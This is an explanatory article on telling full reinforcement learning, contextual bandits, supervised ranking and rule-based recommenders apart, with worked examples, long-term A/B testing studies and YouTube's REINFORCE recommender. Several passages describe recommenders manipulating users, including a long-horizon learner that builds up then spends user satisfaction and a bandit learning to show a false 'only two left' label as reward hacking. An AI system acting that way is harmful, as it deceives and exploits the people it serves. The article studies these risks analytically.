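# Telling full reinforcement learning, contextual bandits and supervised ranking apart in deployed systems

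## Three kinds of learning system and why the label matters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do from the results of its own earlier choices, rather than from a list of correct answers. After each choice it receives a number, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts its behaviour to increase future reward. The usual teaching examples are chess programs, refinery controllers and mobile robots, but people now also apply the term to video feeds, advertising systems and pricing engines.

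Some deployed systems use reinforcement learning. Others use supervised ranking, which sorts items by scores from a model that predicts recorded outcomes such as clicks. Others use a contextual bandit, which learns by trial which action gives the highest reward in each situation, without accounting for how the action affects later situations. Still others follow formulas that people wrote and don't learn at all. These systems can look alike from outside because a feed built in any of these ways may change when its user's behaviour changes. They differ in what the training optimises and where its data come from.

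### One video app

Suppose an app offers each user one video every evening. The *state* is the information about the user that the next choice and its consequences depend on, such as viewing history, device, hour and perhaps the number of football clips the user has already had that week. The *action* is the video the app offers. The *reward* is the number the developers choose to count, here the minutes watched that evening. The *policy* is the rule that maps the state to an action. Vowpal Wabbit's *Contextual Bandits*, a tutorial for an open-source machine-learning library, uses "policy" more narrowly than "model", to mean a model that acts in the world.

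One evening is rarely all that matters to a business, so the theory needs a way to add evenings up. The *return* is the sum of rewards from one step onwards, usually with later rewards discounted. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the standard word for such a learner is *myopic*.

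Suppose the app must choose between a sensational clip and a documentary. The clip brings 5 minutes of viewing tonight but only 1 minute on each of the next two evenings, because it annoys the viewer. The documentary brings 3 minutes tonight and 4 on each of the next two evenings. With a discount factor of γ = 0, the clip has the higher return, 5 to 3. With γ = 0.9, the clip's return over the three evenings is 5 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 6.71, and the documentary's is 3 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 9.84. Changing only the discount factor reverses the order, at about γ = 0.46.

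The time span implied by a discount factor depends on the length of a step. Murphy interprets 1 − γ as the assumed probability that the interaction will end at the next step, so γ = 1 − 1/T suits an agent that expects to run for about T steps. In his example, each step lasts a tenth of a second, so γ = 0.95 corresponds to two seconds. In the video app, where there is one step per evening, it corresponds to about twenty evenings.

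### Supervised ranking

Let x stand for what the app knows about a user, a for a video and y for a recorded outcome, such as the minutes watched. Supervised ranking starts from a file of past triples (x, a, y). It fits a function f(x, a) that predicts y, typically by making the average squared error

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ, aᵢ) − yᵢ)²

as small as possible. When a user opens the app, the system computes f for every video on offer and sorts by the result.

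*Between the Theory & Practice of Contextual Bandits in Recommender Systems* (Li, 2023) describes the classic version of the method, in which the model predicts the ratings that users have not given. Researchers at the advertising company Criteo describe a variant without ratings that removes the last item from each user's history and trains a model to predict it. Such models learn from what people viewed or bought on their own, and do not use the logs of which recommendations the system made and whether they worked.

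In either version, the model is trained only to predict. A person sets the rule to show the highest score first, and the error formula doesn't measure how well that rule works.

### Contextual bandits

At each step, a contextual bandit receives a context (another word for the state in this setting), picks an available action, and receives a reward for that action. It does not find out what the other actions would have earned. Liu and Li (2021), in *A Map of Bandits for E-commerce*, contrast this with ordinary classification, where the correct label of an example is enough to score every possible answer. They call that case "full-information" and recommend supervised learning for it. Their bandit example is a service that recommends one recent film to each customer, with a reward of 1 if the customer watches it and 0 otherwise. If the customer ignores the film, the service still does not know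 whether another would have done better.

The second part of the definition concerns what comes next. Write s for the current state, a for the action and s′ for the next state. A contextual bandit assumes that

p(s′ | s, a) = p(s′),

so the next context arrives with the same probabilities whatever the present context was and whatever the system did. Murphy illustrates the case with online advertising, where the context is the web page a person is looking at, the action is the ad, and the reward is a click. The learner's estimates of which ads work do change with each click or non-click. The flow of pages and people, by assumption, does not.

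It follows from this assumption that a bandit can afford to be myopic. The expected return from taking action a in state s splits into two parts,

R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where R is the expected immediate reward, the sum runs over all possible next states, and V(s′) is the return to expect from s′ onwards. Put p(s′) in place of p(s′ | s, a) and the second part becomes the same number for every action. It then has no bearing on which action is best, whatever the value of γ. The policy that picks the highest immediate reward in each context also collects the highest total.

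Criteo's researchers use a toy example with two contexts, three actions and no data on action c to answer the objection that a bandit is only supervised learning under another name. A reader might raise this objection because choosing the best ad seems to require only a good prediction of clicks.

| | Action a | Action b | Action c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate in the data, context 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | no data |
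| Click rate in the data, context 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | no data |
| Model 1, context 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Model 1, context 2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Model 2, both contexts | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Model 1 predicts far more accurately, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.025 against 0.15 for Model 2 when the four cells with data are weighted equally. But Model 1 gives every action within a context the same score, so it cannot choose between them. Model 2, despite its larger error, correctly picks b over a in both contexts. Neither model's error reflects action c, which might be the best action. To find out, a system has to try c on purpose. This is called *exploration*, and it is the main practical addition of bandit methods.

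Criteo's researchers concede that fitting a click model and showing the item with the highest predicted click rate can be a very strong baseline, especially with a little randomness added. A supervised ranker and a contextual bandit may therefore contain the same click model, and an outsider who knows only that a platform "predicts clicks" cannot tell which one it uses.

### Full reinforcement learning

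Full reinforcement learning drops the assumption that actions leave the next state alone. The formal setting is a *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule p(s′ | s, a) that may depend on both the state and the action, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the current state and action carry everything from the past that matters for what happens next. Given a discount factor, the task is to find the policy with the highest expected return,

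π* = argmax E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the maximum runs over policies. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, states the aim in the same terms, as the policy that maximises expected discounted return.

Here the second part of the split return no longer cancels. An action with a poor immediate reward can be the best choice if it leads to states from which more reward follows, as the documentary did at γ = 0.9. The learner usually does not know the transition rule and has to learn from experience, so it faces the problem of *credit assignment*, which is working out which earlier action deserves credit for a later outcome. Liu and Li's example is a shopping site with search, product, add-to-cart and checkout pages. What a shopper does on the product page depends on the results shown on the search page, and the revenue at the end of the session depends on all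 of the pages. An algorithm that treated each page as a separate bandit problem could not credit a search result for a sale three pages later unless its designers had included that sale in the search page's reward.

### Rule-based systems

A fourth answer is that the system does not learn a policy. A feed sorted by time, an ad slot that goes to the highest bidder, and a shop that sets its price one per cent below its cheapest rival's are all *rule-based systems*, whose decisions follow formulas set by people. Such systems can react quickly and look intelligent. The shop's price may change fifty times a day, but the rule stays the same until somebody edits it. An investigator who dismisses this answer too early may look for a training objective that never existed.

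### Whether a bandit counts as reinforcement learning

Specialists do not agree on where the name "reinforcement learning" begins, and the disagreement falls on contextual bandits.

In its broad usage, "reinforcement learning" includes contextual bandits. In a lecture for an MIT course on reinforcement learning, Li called them "the most widely deployed form of RL" and named Amazon, Facebook, Google, Netflix and Spotify among their everyday users. Liu and Li, both then at Amazon, describe bandits as a special case of reinforcement learning, and the Vowpal Wabbit tutorial presents them as an approach to it. The usage is also old. *Immediate Reward* (Kaelbling, 1996) reported that problems in which actions do not influence state transitions were already called "associative reinforcement learning", and the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning and Data Mining's entry *Associative Reinforcement Learning*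 lists "one-step reinforcement learning" as a synonym. The usage has a good mathematical basis because, as Criteo's researchers point out, a contextual bandit is reinforcement learning in which every episode is one step long. Both methods learn a policy from the rewards of their own actions and have to explore.

The narrow usage, common in textbooks, reserves "full reinforcement learning problem" for cases in which actions affect the next situation as well as the reward. In this usage, contextual bandits are halfway between the simplest bandits, which have no context, and the full problem. This usage is as well justified as the broad one, because delayed consequences make the full problem hard and bandit methods do not deal with them. Writers who prefer the broad usage accept this distinction. The encyclopedia's definition requires generalisation and exploration "but not temporal credit assignment",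 and one of Li's slides describes dependence on past actions "as in full RL".

So the two camps agree about how the systems work but differ over how broadly to use the term "reinforcement learning", and that difference has a large effect on public statements. The claim "this platform uses reinforcement learning" is true in both senses if the platform runs full reinforcement learning, and false in both if it runs supervised ranking, since even Li puts rating prediction under "Non-RL approaches". If the platform runs a contextual bandit, the claim is true in Li's sense and false in the narrow one. An engineer who makes the claim in a conference talk and a spokesperson who denies it to a journalist may therefore be describing the same bandit without either of them lying.

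The term "reinforcement learning" is also ambiguous because it names both a class of problems and the methods for solving them. A feed whose suggestions shape what its users want next month poses a full reinforcement learning problem, whatever software the company runs, but the company may still treat it as a bandit or prediction problem. Li says the standard bandit assumptions "almost never hold in practice", though they are good enough in many applications. Criteo's researchers admit that their own assumption of independence is not perfectly true, because the system serves the same user more than once. The fact that a feed changes its users therefore doesn't show that it uses reinforcement learning, because that fact describes the problem rather than the method. The terms "contextual bandit" and "full reinforcement learning" avoid most of this confusion because both camps understand them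 the same way.

### What depends on the label

The label matters first because it affects which failures to expect. Training doesn't push a myopic learner to sacrifice reward now for reward later. Suppose a video bores a viewer tonight but makes that viewer easier to hook next week. Under full reinforcement learning with a discount factor near 1, next week's minutes count towards tonight's choice, so training can reinforce showing the video. Under a bandit or a supervised ranker whose target is tonight's minutes, the video scores badly, and training makes the system less likely to choose it. Exploration is only a partial exception. A bandit that explores gives up some short-run reward to learn which actions yield more reward, but training gives it no credit for any change in the viewer.

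Myopic systems can still do harm. In the example of the clip and the documentary, the myopic app picks the clip and loses the viewing it would have had on later evenings. Over months, such a feed can wear down its users' patience or shift their tastes, though its training does not measure these side effects or optimise for them. With full reinforcement learning, an investigator also has to consider whether a change in users came about because it raised the return. That possibility is only a reason to look, since training with a weak algorithm or a short horizon may never find a policy that produces such a change. An organisation can also select for longer-term effects when its algorithm is myopic, for example if managers keep whichever version of the feed has the best monthly retention.

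The right remedy also depends on the label. Ordering a company to lower its discount factor would achieve nothing if the system were a supervised ranker, which has no discount factor, or a contextual bandit, whose choices don't depend on one. For a supervised ranker, the useful changes are to the outcome it predicts, the way its scores are turned into a ranking, and the data, which may contain little about items the system seldom showed. For a bandit, the useful changes are to the reward and the exploration. If the harm builds up over many steps, however, a better one-step reward may not fix it. Liu and Li advise that a bandit may not be the best formulation when long-term effects are significant, even if it remains a good starting point. For a rule-based system, the remedy is to change the rule and ask who set it.

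Moving from a myopic system to full reinforcement learning is sometimes proposed as a cure, but a longer horizon helps only as far as the reward measures something worth having. At γ = 0.9 the app favors the documentary because people come back after watching it. It would also favor a video that brought people back by making them anxious or dependent, because its return counts only minutes.

Finally, the label affects what an incident can show about reinforcement learning. Researchers and policymakers want to know whether systems that optimise over long horizons learn to manipulate the people they serve, and they may look to deployed feeds for evidence. If a feed used a supervised ranker to order items by predicted clicks, its harms are evidence about click prediction and provide very little evidence about long-horizon optimisation. Counting them as a reinforcement learning failure makes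 the method's record look worse than the evidence supports. Readers can just as easily make the opposite error. A company running a bandit that experiments on millions of people can truthfully deny using reinforcement learning in the narrow sense, and a reader who takes the denial broadly will miss the experiments. The label doesn't settle who is to blame, and a person harmed by a feed has the same complaint whichever method chose the videos.

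### Three tests

Since the name alone is so unreliable, classification has to rest on how the system works, and three tests do most of the work.

- **Control:** a system has something to gain from looking ahead only if its actions change the users, rivals or budgets that it later faces.
- **Delayed credit:** a system runs full reinforcement learning only if its training credits earlier actions with rewards that arrive at later steps.
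- **Data and retraining:** the way a system's operators gather its data, and how often they retrain it, show whether it learns from trials of its own or from records of whatever an earlier policy happened to show.

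## Do the system's actions change what it later faces?

The control test contains three questions. In the video app, the first is whether offering a clip tonight changes the viewer, or the app's record of the viewer, tomorrow (*effect*). The second is whether any model in the app estimates that change (*representation*). The third is whether the policy's training takes the change into account, so that tonight's offer gains or loses credit for the viewing it leads to tomorrow (*optimisation*).

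In Markov decision process notation, the system's actions have an effect if the true probabilities p(s′ | s, a) differ between actions. The software represents that effect if it estimates the next state, or some summary of it, using the action as an input. It optimises for the effect if the quantity that training maximises includes V(s′), the return from the next state onwards, or the later rewards that make up that return.

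The same system can get different answers on whether it changes its users, whether it models that change and whether it optimises for it. A ranker trained on tonight's viewing minutes can change its viewers while no part of the software estimates the change. A music service might build a model that predicts cancellations from the number of ads each listener hears, but use it only to forecast revenue. It would then model the effect of its ads without training its ad policy on that effect. A system can also optimise for such effects without modelling them. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) explains that *model-free* reinforcement learning improves a policy without learning the transition rule directly. It needs only sequences of states, actions and rewards, because the effects of early actions show up in later rewards. A system with no model of user change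 may therefore still use full reinforcement learning, and only whether it optimises for the later effects of its actions separates that method from the others.

### Why almost every large recommender has an effect

A recommender changes its own future inputs almost by construction. Large recommenders usually choose items partly from each person's viewing history, and people watch much of what they recommend. Gilbert and colleagues cite a 2018 report that recommended videos accounted for over 70 per cent of views on YouTube. On such a site, offering a football clip today makes a football clip in tomorrow's history more likely, so p(s′ | s, a) depends on a even if nobody's tastes change.

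Users' habits also seem to change, though slowly. Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019) cite two findings from Google's services in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*. Changes in the quality and number of search ads altered how likely people were to click over a period of months, and making YouTube's recommendations more varied produced similarly slow and persistent changes in engagement. They estimate that a recommender's policy can influence a user's hidden state over as many as 10,000 to 100,000 steps.

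Systems that don't learn also affect what they later face. A chronological feed influences what people spend the evening reading by showing them the latest posts, and a bidding program that follows a fixed formula has less of its daily budget left after each ad it buys. Because the answer is "yes" for nearly every system, a "yes" does almost nothing to tell them apart. A "no" is rare but more informative. For example, a shop that chooses banners for anonymous visitors who never return gains nothing by planning ahead.

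### Control, behavioural and exogenous feedback

Gilbert and colleagues, writing for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley, sort these loops into three types. In *control feedback*, a policy observes its environment, acts on it and then observes the result. Their example is a thermostat that reads the temperature and turns the furnace on or off. The thermostat handles changing weather with a fixed rule. Because engineers wrote that rule, people don't usually call this reinforcement learning.

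*Behavioural feedback* changes the rule itself, through trial and error. A smart thermostat has this kind of feedback if it adjusts how quickly it turns on the furnace based on how steady it has kept the room's temperature. *Exogenous feedback* runs through parts of the world that the system's designers left out of its states and actions. Video makers who notice that a recommender favours outrage may produce more of it, which gradually changes the videos available to recommend.

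An appendix to the paper compares common learning frameworks by the loops each one models.

| Framework | How it learns | Control feedback in the model? | Behavioural feedback in the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online learning | Predicts each new data point, then sees the right answer | No | Weak and one-way |
| Active learning | Chooses which data points to ask about | No | Yes |
| Contextual bandit | Tries actions and sees their rewards | No | Yes |
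| Offline reinforcement learning | Learns a policy from a fixed set of past data | Yes | No |
| Online reinforcement learning | Learns a policy from its own continuing trials | Yes | Yes |

Live experimentation is a poor sign of full reinforcement learning, as the rows for bandits and offline reinforcement learning show. An investigator who looks only for experiments on users will flag bandits, which explore constantly but treat each context as unaffected by their earlier actions. The investigator will also miss offline learners, which never explore but can learn to give up reward now for reward later.

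However, the paper uses "control feedback" in two senses. The thermostat has it because its actions and observations form a loop in the world. A bandit that picks videos for the same people every evening is in the same kind of loop. When Gilbert and colleagues write that bandits do not consider control feedback, they mean that the framework assumes there is no such loop. The thermostat example therefore concerns the effect of a system's actions, while the entry for bandits concerns what the method represents and optimises.

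They acknowledge this gap, writing that if a framework ignores control feedback, the environment's dynamics are "offloaded as exo-feedback". The changes still happen, but designers have to handle them by other means. For example, engineers add hand-made rules for novelty and diversity because a model of a person's preferences does not include that person getting bored.

### Are bandits "not optimized to be manipulative"?

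Gilbert and colleagues write that because a bandit has no need to plan how it will affect its environment, the resulting algorithms "are not optimized to be manipulative". This follows from the bandit's one-step reward, but it is a claim about optimisation, not about what happens to users.

A toy model by Mladenov and colleagues makes the difference visible. A service can recommend two kinds of item. "Chocolate" is provocative or distracting content that gets high engagement at once but lowers the user's satisfaction with the service. "Kale" gets less engagement at once but raises satisfaction. The service cannot observe satisfaction directly. It depends on a running score p of past recommendations, which each new item updates:

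p ← βp + 1 after kale, and p ← βp − 1 after chocolate,

where β, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how long the past continues to count. Satisfaction is an S-shaped function of the score, s = 1/(1 + e^(−τp)), where τ sets how sharply it responds. In the simplest version, expected engagement is s times a constant, and chocolate has the larger constant.

In this example, β = 0.9, τ = 0.3, and the constants are 10 minutes for chocolate and 6 for kale. These values are illustrative and make satisfaction change much faster than it would in practice. A user who starts at p = 0 has a satisfaction of 0.5, so chocolate brings 5 minutes and kale 3. A myopic learner keeps picking chocolate because it brings more minutes than kale at every level of satisfaction. The score p falls towards −10, satisfaction falls to about 0.05, and each recommendation eventually brings only about half a minute. If the service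 had offered only kale, satisfaction would have risen to about 0.95 and each recommendation would have brought about 5.7 minutes. The myopic learner has greatly changed its user and reduced its own reward, although its objective contains no term for the change.

In the same model, a long horizon is not necessarily the safe choice. Mladenov and colleagues calculate that kale has the higher long-run value when satisfaction is low, but that chocolate overtakes it above a certain level. A learner that followed those values would build up a user's satisfaction by recommending kale, then use some of it up by recommending chocolate. That is closer to the ordinary meaning of manipulation than anything the myopic learner does. The values are hard to learn, though, because the difference between the two items is small at every level of satisfaction, and a little noise makes them practically indistinguishable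 over much of the range.

The claim about bandits also leaves out manipulation that increases reward within a single step. Suppose a shop's bandit can choose whether to put a false "only two left" label on a product, and its reward is a purchase on the same page. If the label increases purchases, the bandit will learn to use it. Gilbert and colleagues do say that bandits are still vulnerable to *reward hacking*, in which a system gets high reward in ways its designers did not want. Repeated retraining can also complicate the claim.

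### How to measure a change in users

Companies normally test a change with an A/B test, which gives version A to one random group and version B to another and compares the results. Many such tests cannot detect a lasting change in users. If a company randomises *impressions* (the single occasions on which the system shows something), the same person gets A on one page and B on the next. Any lasting change in that person then affects the results for both versions equally, so comparing them does not reveal it.

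Suppose version A shows one ad per page and gets 10 clicks per 100 pages, while version B shows two ads and at first gets 12. People who see only B for several months start to ignore ads and click 20 per cent less often than they otherwise would. People who see an even mixture of A and B click 10 per cent less often.

| Clicks per 100 pages | Version A | Version B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
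| First day | 10 | 12 | +20% |
| After months, impressions randomised | 9 | 10.8 | +20% |
| After months, users randomised | 10 | 9.6 | −4% |

The impression-level test gives the same 20 per cent gain however long it runs, because no user in it is shown only B. A company that launched B on that evidence would get fewer clicks.

Besides randomising users, the test has to last long enough for their habits to change, and it has to separate the effect of those changed habits from the immediate effect of what is on the screen. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google's search ads group did both when studying *ads blindness*, a decline in how likely people are to click on ads, and its opposite, *sightedness*.

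Their experiments had three periods. First, both groups got version A, to check that they behaved alike. Then one group stayed on A while the other got B, usually for about three months. Each browser cookie (their stand-in for a user) stayed in the same group during that time. Finally, both groups got the same version again. Since the pages no longer differed, any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the groups had seen before. In the example above, with everyone back on A, the former A group would still click 10 times per 100 pages and the former B group only 8.

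A long A/B test without the final period would not have isolated the long-term effect. The immediate difference between A and B shifts with the seasons and with other updates to the system, and even a small shift can hide the long-term effect. Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to correct for these shifts with a statistical model.

The final period produces no result until the treatment ends, so they added another comparison. Each day they took a new random set of cookies from a large pool that almost always got A, and gave those cookies B for that day. These cookies and the long-term B group got the same treatment that day but had different histories, so the gap between them showed how much the long-term group had changed.

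They followed 10 changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. In each case, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, and exponential curves with a common learning rate fitted this reasonably well. The direction depended on the quality of the ads people had seen. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), their conference paper, measures that quality by the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it leads to. Google acted on the findings by changing its auction's ad-ranking function in 2011 to allow for the long-term impact of showing an ad, and by cutting the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

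This is strong evidence of an effect, though it comes from Google employees and describes whole groups rather than individuals. Cookies that survive for months may belong to unusual people, which could bias the results. The researchers respond that ad quality predicts the changes they measured, and that there is no obvious reason for it to predict a bias in cookies.

The Google case also shows people doing by hand what full reinforcement learning would automate. Staff measured how ads change users, built models to predict the change, and used those models to write objectives for the ad system. Their account doesn't mention a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Gilbert and colleagues call this kind of strategic use of ordinary machine learning "human-driven RL", but the term does not describe the software itself.

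Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, compared fixed and reshuffled groups in much the same way, but used member accounts instead of cookies. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes the company's data scientists, describes a year-long Facebook experiment in which some people received only a few notifications. They used Facebook less at first, but by the end of the year they were using it more. The post mentions no final period in which all groups were treated the same, so a change in users is the likely explanation but not the only one. Drawing on Microsoft's experience, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) note in *Novelty and Primacy* that the measured effect of a change can drift for several reasons besides learning by users.

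*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on feed ranking that the researchers ran without X's cooperation. They randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The study was completed by 4,965 people. Because 76 per cent of participants had started on the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent on the chronological one, it tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

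Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made them 0.12 standard deviations more conservative (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of questions about policy and current news. They were also more likely to follow a conservative account than people who stayed on the chronological feed (11.7 per cent compared with 8.0 per cent). The switch had no significant effect on partisanship or on hostility between the parties. Among people who began on the algorithmic feed, turning it off changed none of the political attitudes, even though this group was about three times as large.

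Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the accounts that people follow. The algorithm led users to conservative activists, and users who followed them kept doing so after the algorithm was turned off. If they are right, the list of followed accounts is part of the state that earlier recommendations changed, and it shapes even a chronological feed. The persistence is partly an inference, because the study did not end by putting both groups on the same feed. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also respond differently from the majority. Even so, the result makes it hard to deny that the system's recommendations changed what it later faced. It provides no evidence about how X trained its feed, since a supervised ranker, a bandit or full reinforcement learning could all have produced it.

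### Applying the test

An investigator should put the three questions to the operator, or to the operator's published documents, one at a time.

| Question | What to ask for | What counts as yes | What does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Long experiments that randomise users | A difference that remains when both groups get the same treatment | A gain in a short test or an impression-level test |
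| Representation | The inputs and outputs of each model | A model that takes the action as input and predicts the user's next state | A model that takes past behaviour as input and predicts a click |
| Optimisation | The objective used in training | Rewards from later steps, or an estimate of them, that count towards an earlier action | A statement that the company cares about long-term value |

Large platforms can often tell from data they already hold whether a system's actions change what it later faces. Collis notes in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that companies such as Facebook keep a *holdout group*, a set of users who get none of the changes under test, to measure the combined impact of many changes over a long time. If an operator provides no such data, it is reasonable to assume that any large recommender has this effect and move on to the other questions. A test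 that found no change over a few days is not a reason to conclude that there is no effect.

A system can use viewing history as an input without modelling how its users change, and confusing the two is the most common mistake. Gilbert and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the big social media sites largely relied on static machine learning adapted to watch histories. Such a ranker computes f(x, a), the predicted click on video a given inputs x, which might include the last fifty videos watched. After three football clips, x is different, so the scores are different, and the feed appears to be leading the viewer somewhere. However, the ranker does not compute the history that would follow from showing a fourth football clip.

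A model that predicts the next video a person will watch can estimate how showing one video rather than another would change what follows only if the recommendation is a separate input. Otherwise, it describes how viewing tends to continue, which is easy to mistake for a transition rule.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Search Story Recommendation* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that models how its actions affect what it later faces. The system recommends short shopping guides that appear among search results, and was tested on data from the Chinese retailer JD.com. A *reward model* predicts whether the user will click on a product. A separate *transition model* takes the user's current features, the search query, the guide on display and the user's response to it, and produces updated features and a prediction of the next query. Training compares that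 prediction with the query the user actually entered next. The recommendation policy is then trained on simulated sessions to maximise the discounted sum of rewards over a whole series of searches, so the system both represents the later effects of its actions and optimises for them. The user's history feeds into both the reward model and the transition model, so an investigator has to check what each model predicts as well as its inputs.

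## Does the learning credit delayed outcomes?

Whether a system optimises for the later effects of its actions depends on its *horizon*, which is how long after an action a reward can arrive and still count towards that action in training. The horizon is part of the training objective, so an investigator has to look for it in a formula or in code. The company's goals may not match it, because a company can want its users to be satisfied for years while its software optimises for the next click.

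### A fresh viewer and a tired one

Suppose a video app offers two items, and each viewer is either fresh or tired. Item A is more absorbing but leaves the viewer tired. Item B is a little duller but leaves the viewer fresh.

| Viewer now | Item shown | Minutes watched | Viewer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | A | 10 | Tired |
| Fresh | B | 8 | Fresh |
| Tired | A | 4 | Tired |
| Tired | B | 3 | Fresh |

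A myopic learner compares 10 with 8 and 4 with 3, so it always shows A. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always showing A to a tired viewer is worth 4 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 4 + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 minutes. A fresh viewer watches for 10 minutes and then becomes tired, so always showing A from a fresh start is worth 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46 minutes. Always showing B from the same start brings 8 minutes at every step and is worth 8/(1 − 0.9) = 80 minutes.

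No mixture of the two does better. If we always show B, the value of a tired viewer is 3 + 0.9 × 80 = 75. Showing A once to a fresh viewer and then returning to B gives 10 + 0.9 × 75 = 77.5, which is less than 80. Showing A once to a tired viewer gives 4 + 0.9 × 75 = 71.5, which is less than 75. Showing A even once lowers the value in both states, so always showing B is optimal.

The myopic learner loses those minutes even if it identifies every tired viewer and predicts every viewing time correctly. More data or a better prediction model would not change its choice, because its objective leaves out A's effect on the next step.

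A discount factor above zero doesn't guarantee the better policy either. In this example, always showing A is optimal up to γ = 1/6. Between 1/6 and 0.4, the optimal policy shows A to fresh viewers and B to tired ones. Above 0.4, it always shows B.

### Reading the horizon from an objective

Four parts of a training objective set its horizon.

| Part | What it controls | What one-step learning looks like |
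|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | How much later rewards count | γ = 0, or no γ and no sum over time |
| Trajectory | How many successive actions training connects | Each record stands alone |
| Reward window | How much clock time the reward covers | Only the response to the item itself |
| Target | What number training assigns to an action | No later rewards and no estimate of them |

A discount factor of 0.99 has no effect if every *trajectory* (the run of states, actions and rewards that training treats as connected) ends after one action. Its effect also depends on what counts as a step, which might be a video, a page, a whole visit or, in systems built like language models, a fragment of an item's code number.

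When a trajectory ends too early, the learner misses later outcomes. Suppose the app trains on two-step trajectories without discounting and starts with a fresh viewer. Showing B and then A brings 18 minutes, compared with 16 for B twice and 14 for A twice. The learner therefore shows B first, which keeps the viewer fresh, and then A, which uses up that freshness, because outcomes after the second step don't count.

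The target can take two forms in full reinforcement learning. One is the sum of the rewards that actually followed the action, up to the end of the trajectory or the reward window. The other is *bootstrapping*, which adds the immediate reward to the learner's own current estimate of what the next state is worth:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where Q(s′, a′) is the estimated return from taking action a′ in the next state s′, and the maximum runs over the available actions. The table shows the estimates for the two-item app if they all start at zero and γ = 0.9.

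| Estimates | Fresh, A | Fresh, B | Tired, A | Tired, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one pass | 10 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| After two passes | 13.6 | 17 | 7.6 | 12 |
| After many passes | 77.5 | 80 | 71.5 | 75 |

After one pass, the learner still prefers A in both states. On the second pass, B gets credit for leading to a fresh viewer, whose estimated value was 10 after the first pass, and the order reverses. The estimates converge on the infinite-horizon values even though each record covers a single step. An investigator who finds one-step records in a company's training data therefore still needs to see the training target to tell whether the learning credits delayed outcomes.

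### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

The clearest published case of a large feed that credits later outcomes comes from Google. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a learner that YouTube ran as one of many *candidate generators*, which form the early stage of a recommender and cut millions of items down to a short list. A separate model ranked what they proposed.

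The state combines a summary of the user's past interactions with details such as page, device and time. A recurrent neural network reads events in order and updates the summary after each one. Unlike the JD.com system's transition model, this network does not forecast how the user would respond to a different video, although Chen and colleagues call it a model of state transitions.

The action is the choice of a video. The policy gives every video in the catalogue a probability,

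π(a | s) = exp(s · v_a) / Σ exp(s · v_a′),

where v_a is a list of learned numbers describing video a, and the sum runs over all videos. The better a video's numbers match the state, the more likely the policy is to choose it.

The reward reflects what the user does with a video, and a recommendation that the user ignores gets a reward of zero. Training adds up later rewards over 4 to 10 hours to form the discounted return Rₜ. Chen and colleagues give no value for the discount factor γ and say they use it to reduce noise in the training estimates.

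REINFORCE, the algorithm in the paper's title, changes the policy's parameters in the direction

Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that most quickly raises the log-probability of the recorded action. Actions with larger returns get a larger push. In the two-item app, a three-step run of A gives its first action a return of 10 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 16.84, and a run of B gives 8 + 7.2 + 6.48 = 21.68. Training on returns therefore pushes harder towards B, whereas training on immediate rewards would push harder towards A. This is a crude form of credit assignment, since an action gets credit for everything that followed it, deserved or not. Only an average over many trajectories shows which actions helped.

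The recorded actions came from earlier versions of the learner and from YouTube's other recommenders, so the records over-represent whatever those systems liked to show. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues multiply each update by the *off-policy weight*

π(a | s) / β(a | s),

where β is the *logging policy*, the policy that was running when the data were recorded. If the old systems chose a video one time in a hundred and the new policy would choose it five times in a hundred, the record counts five times. Because many of the old systems were outside the team's control, it could not log their probabilities and trained a second output of the network to estimate β.

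An exact correction would also multiply in the ratios for all later actions and adjust for differences in which states the two policies reach. Chen and colleagues keep only the ratio for the current action because the full product makes the estimates very noisy. This weakens long-term learning because the return credited to a video reflects what followed under the old recommenders, and the new policy might have recommended something else next.

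They tested the weight in a simulation with ten items, whose rewards run from 1 to 10, and a logging policy that favoured the worst items. The logging policy earns an average of 4 per choice. Without the weight, the learned policy concentrates on the middle items and earns 5.5. With the weight, it finds the best item and earns 10. The simulation has no states and its actions have no later effects, so it tests whether the weight corrects for skewed data, not whether the learning credits delayed outcomes.

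The *top-K correction* deals with the fact that YouTube shows several videos at a time. If the system draws K videos from the policy, a video with probability π appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − π)^K. Chen and colleagues train the policy on this second probability, which multiplies each update by

K(1 − π)^(K−1).

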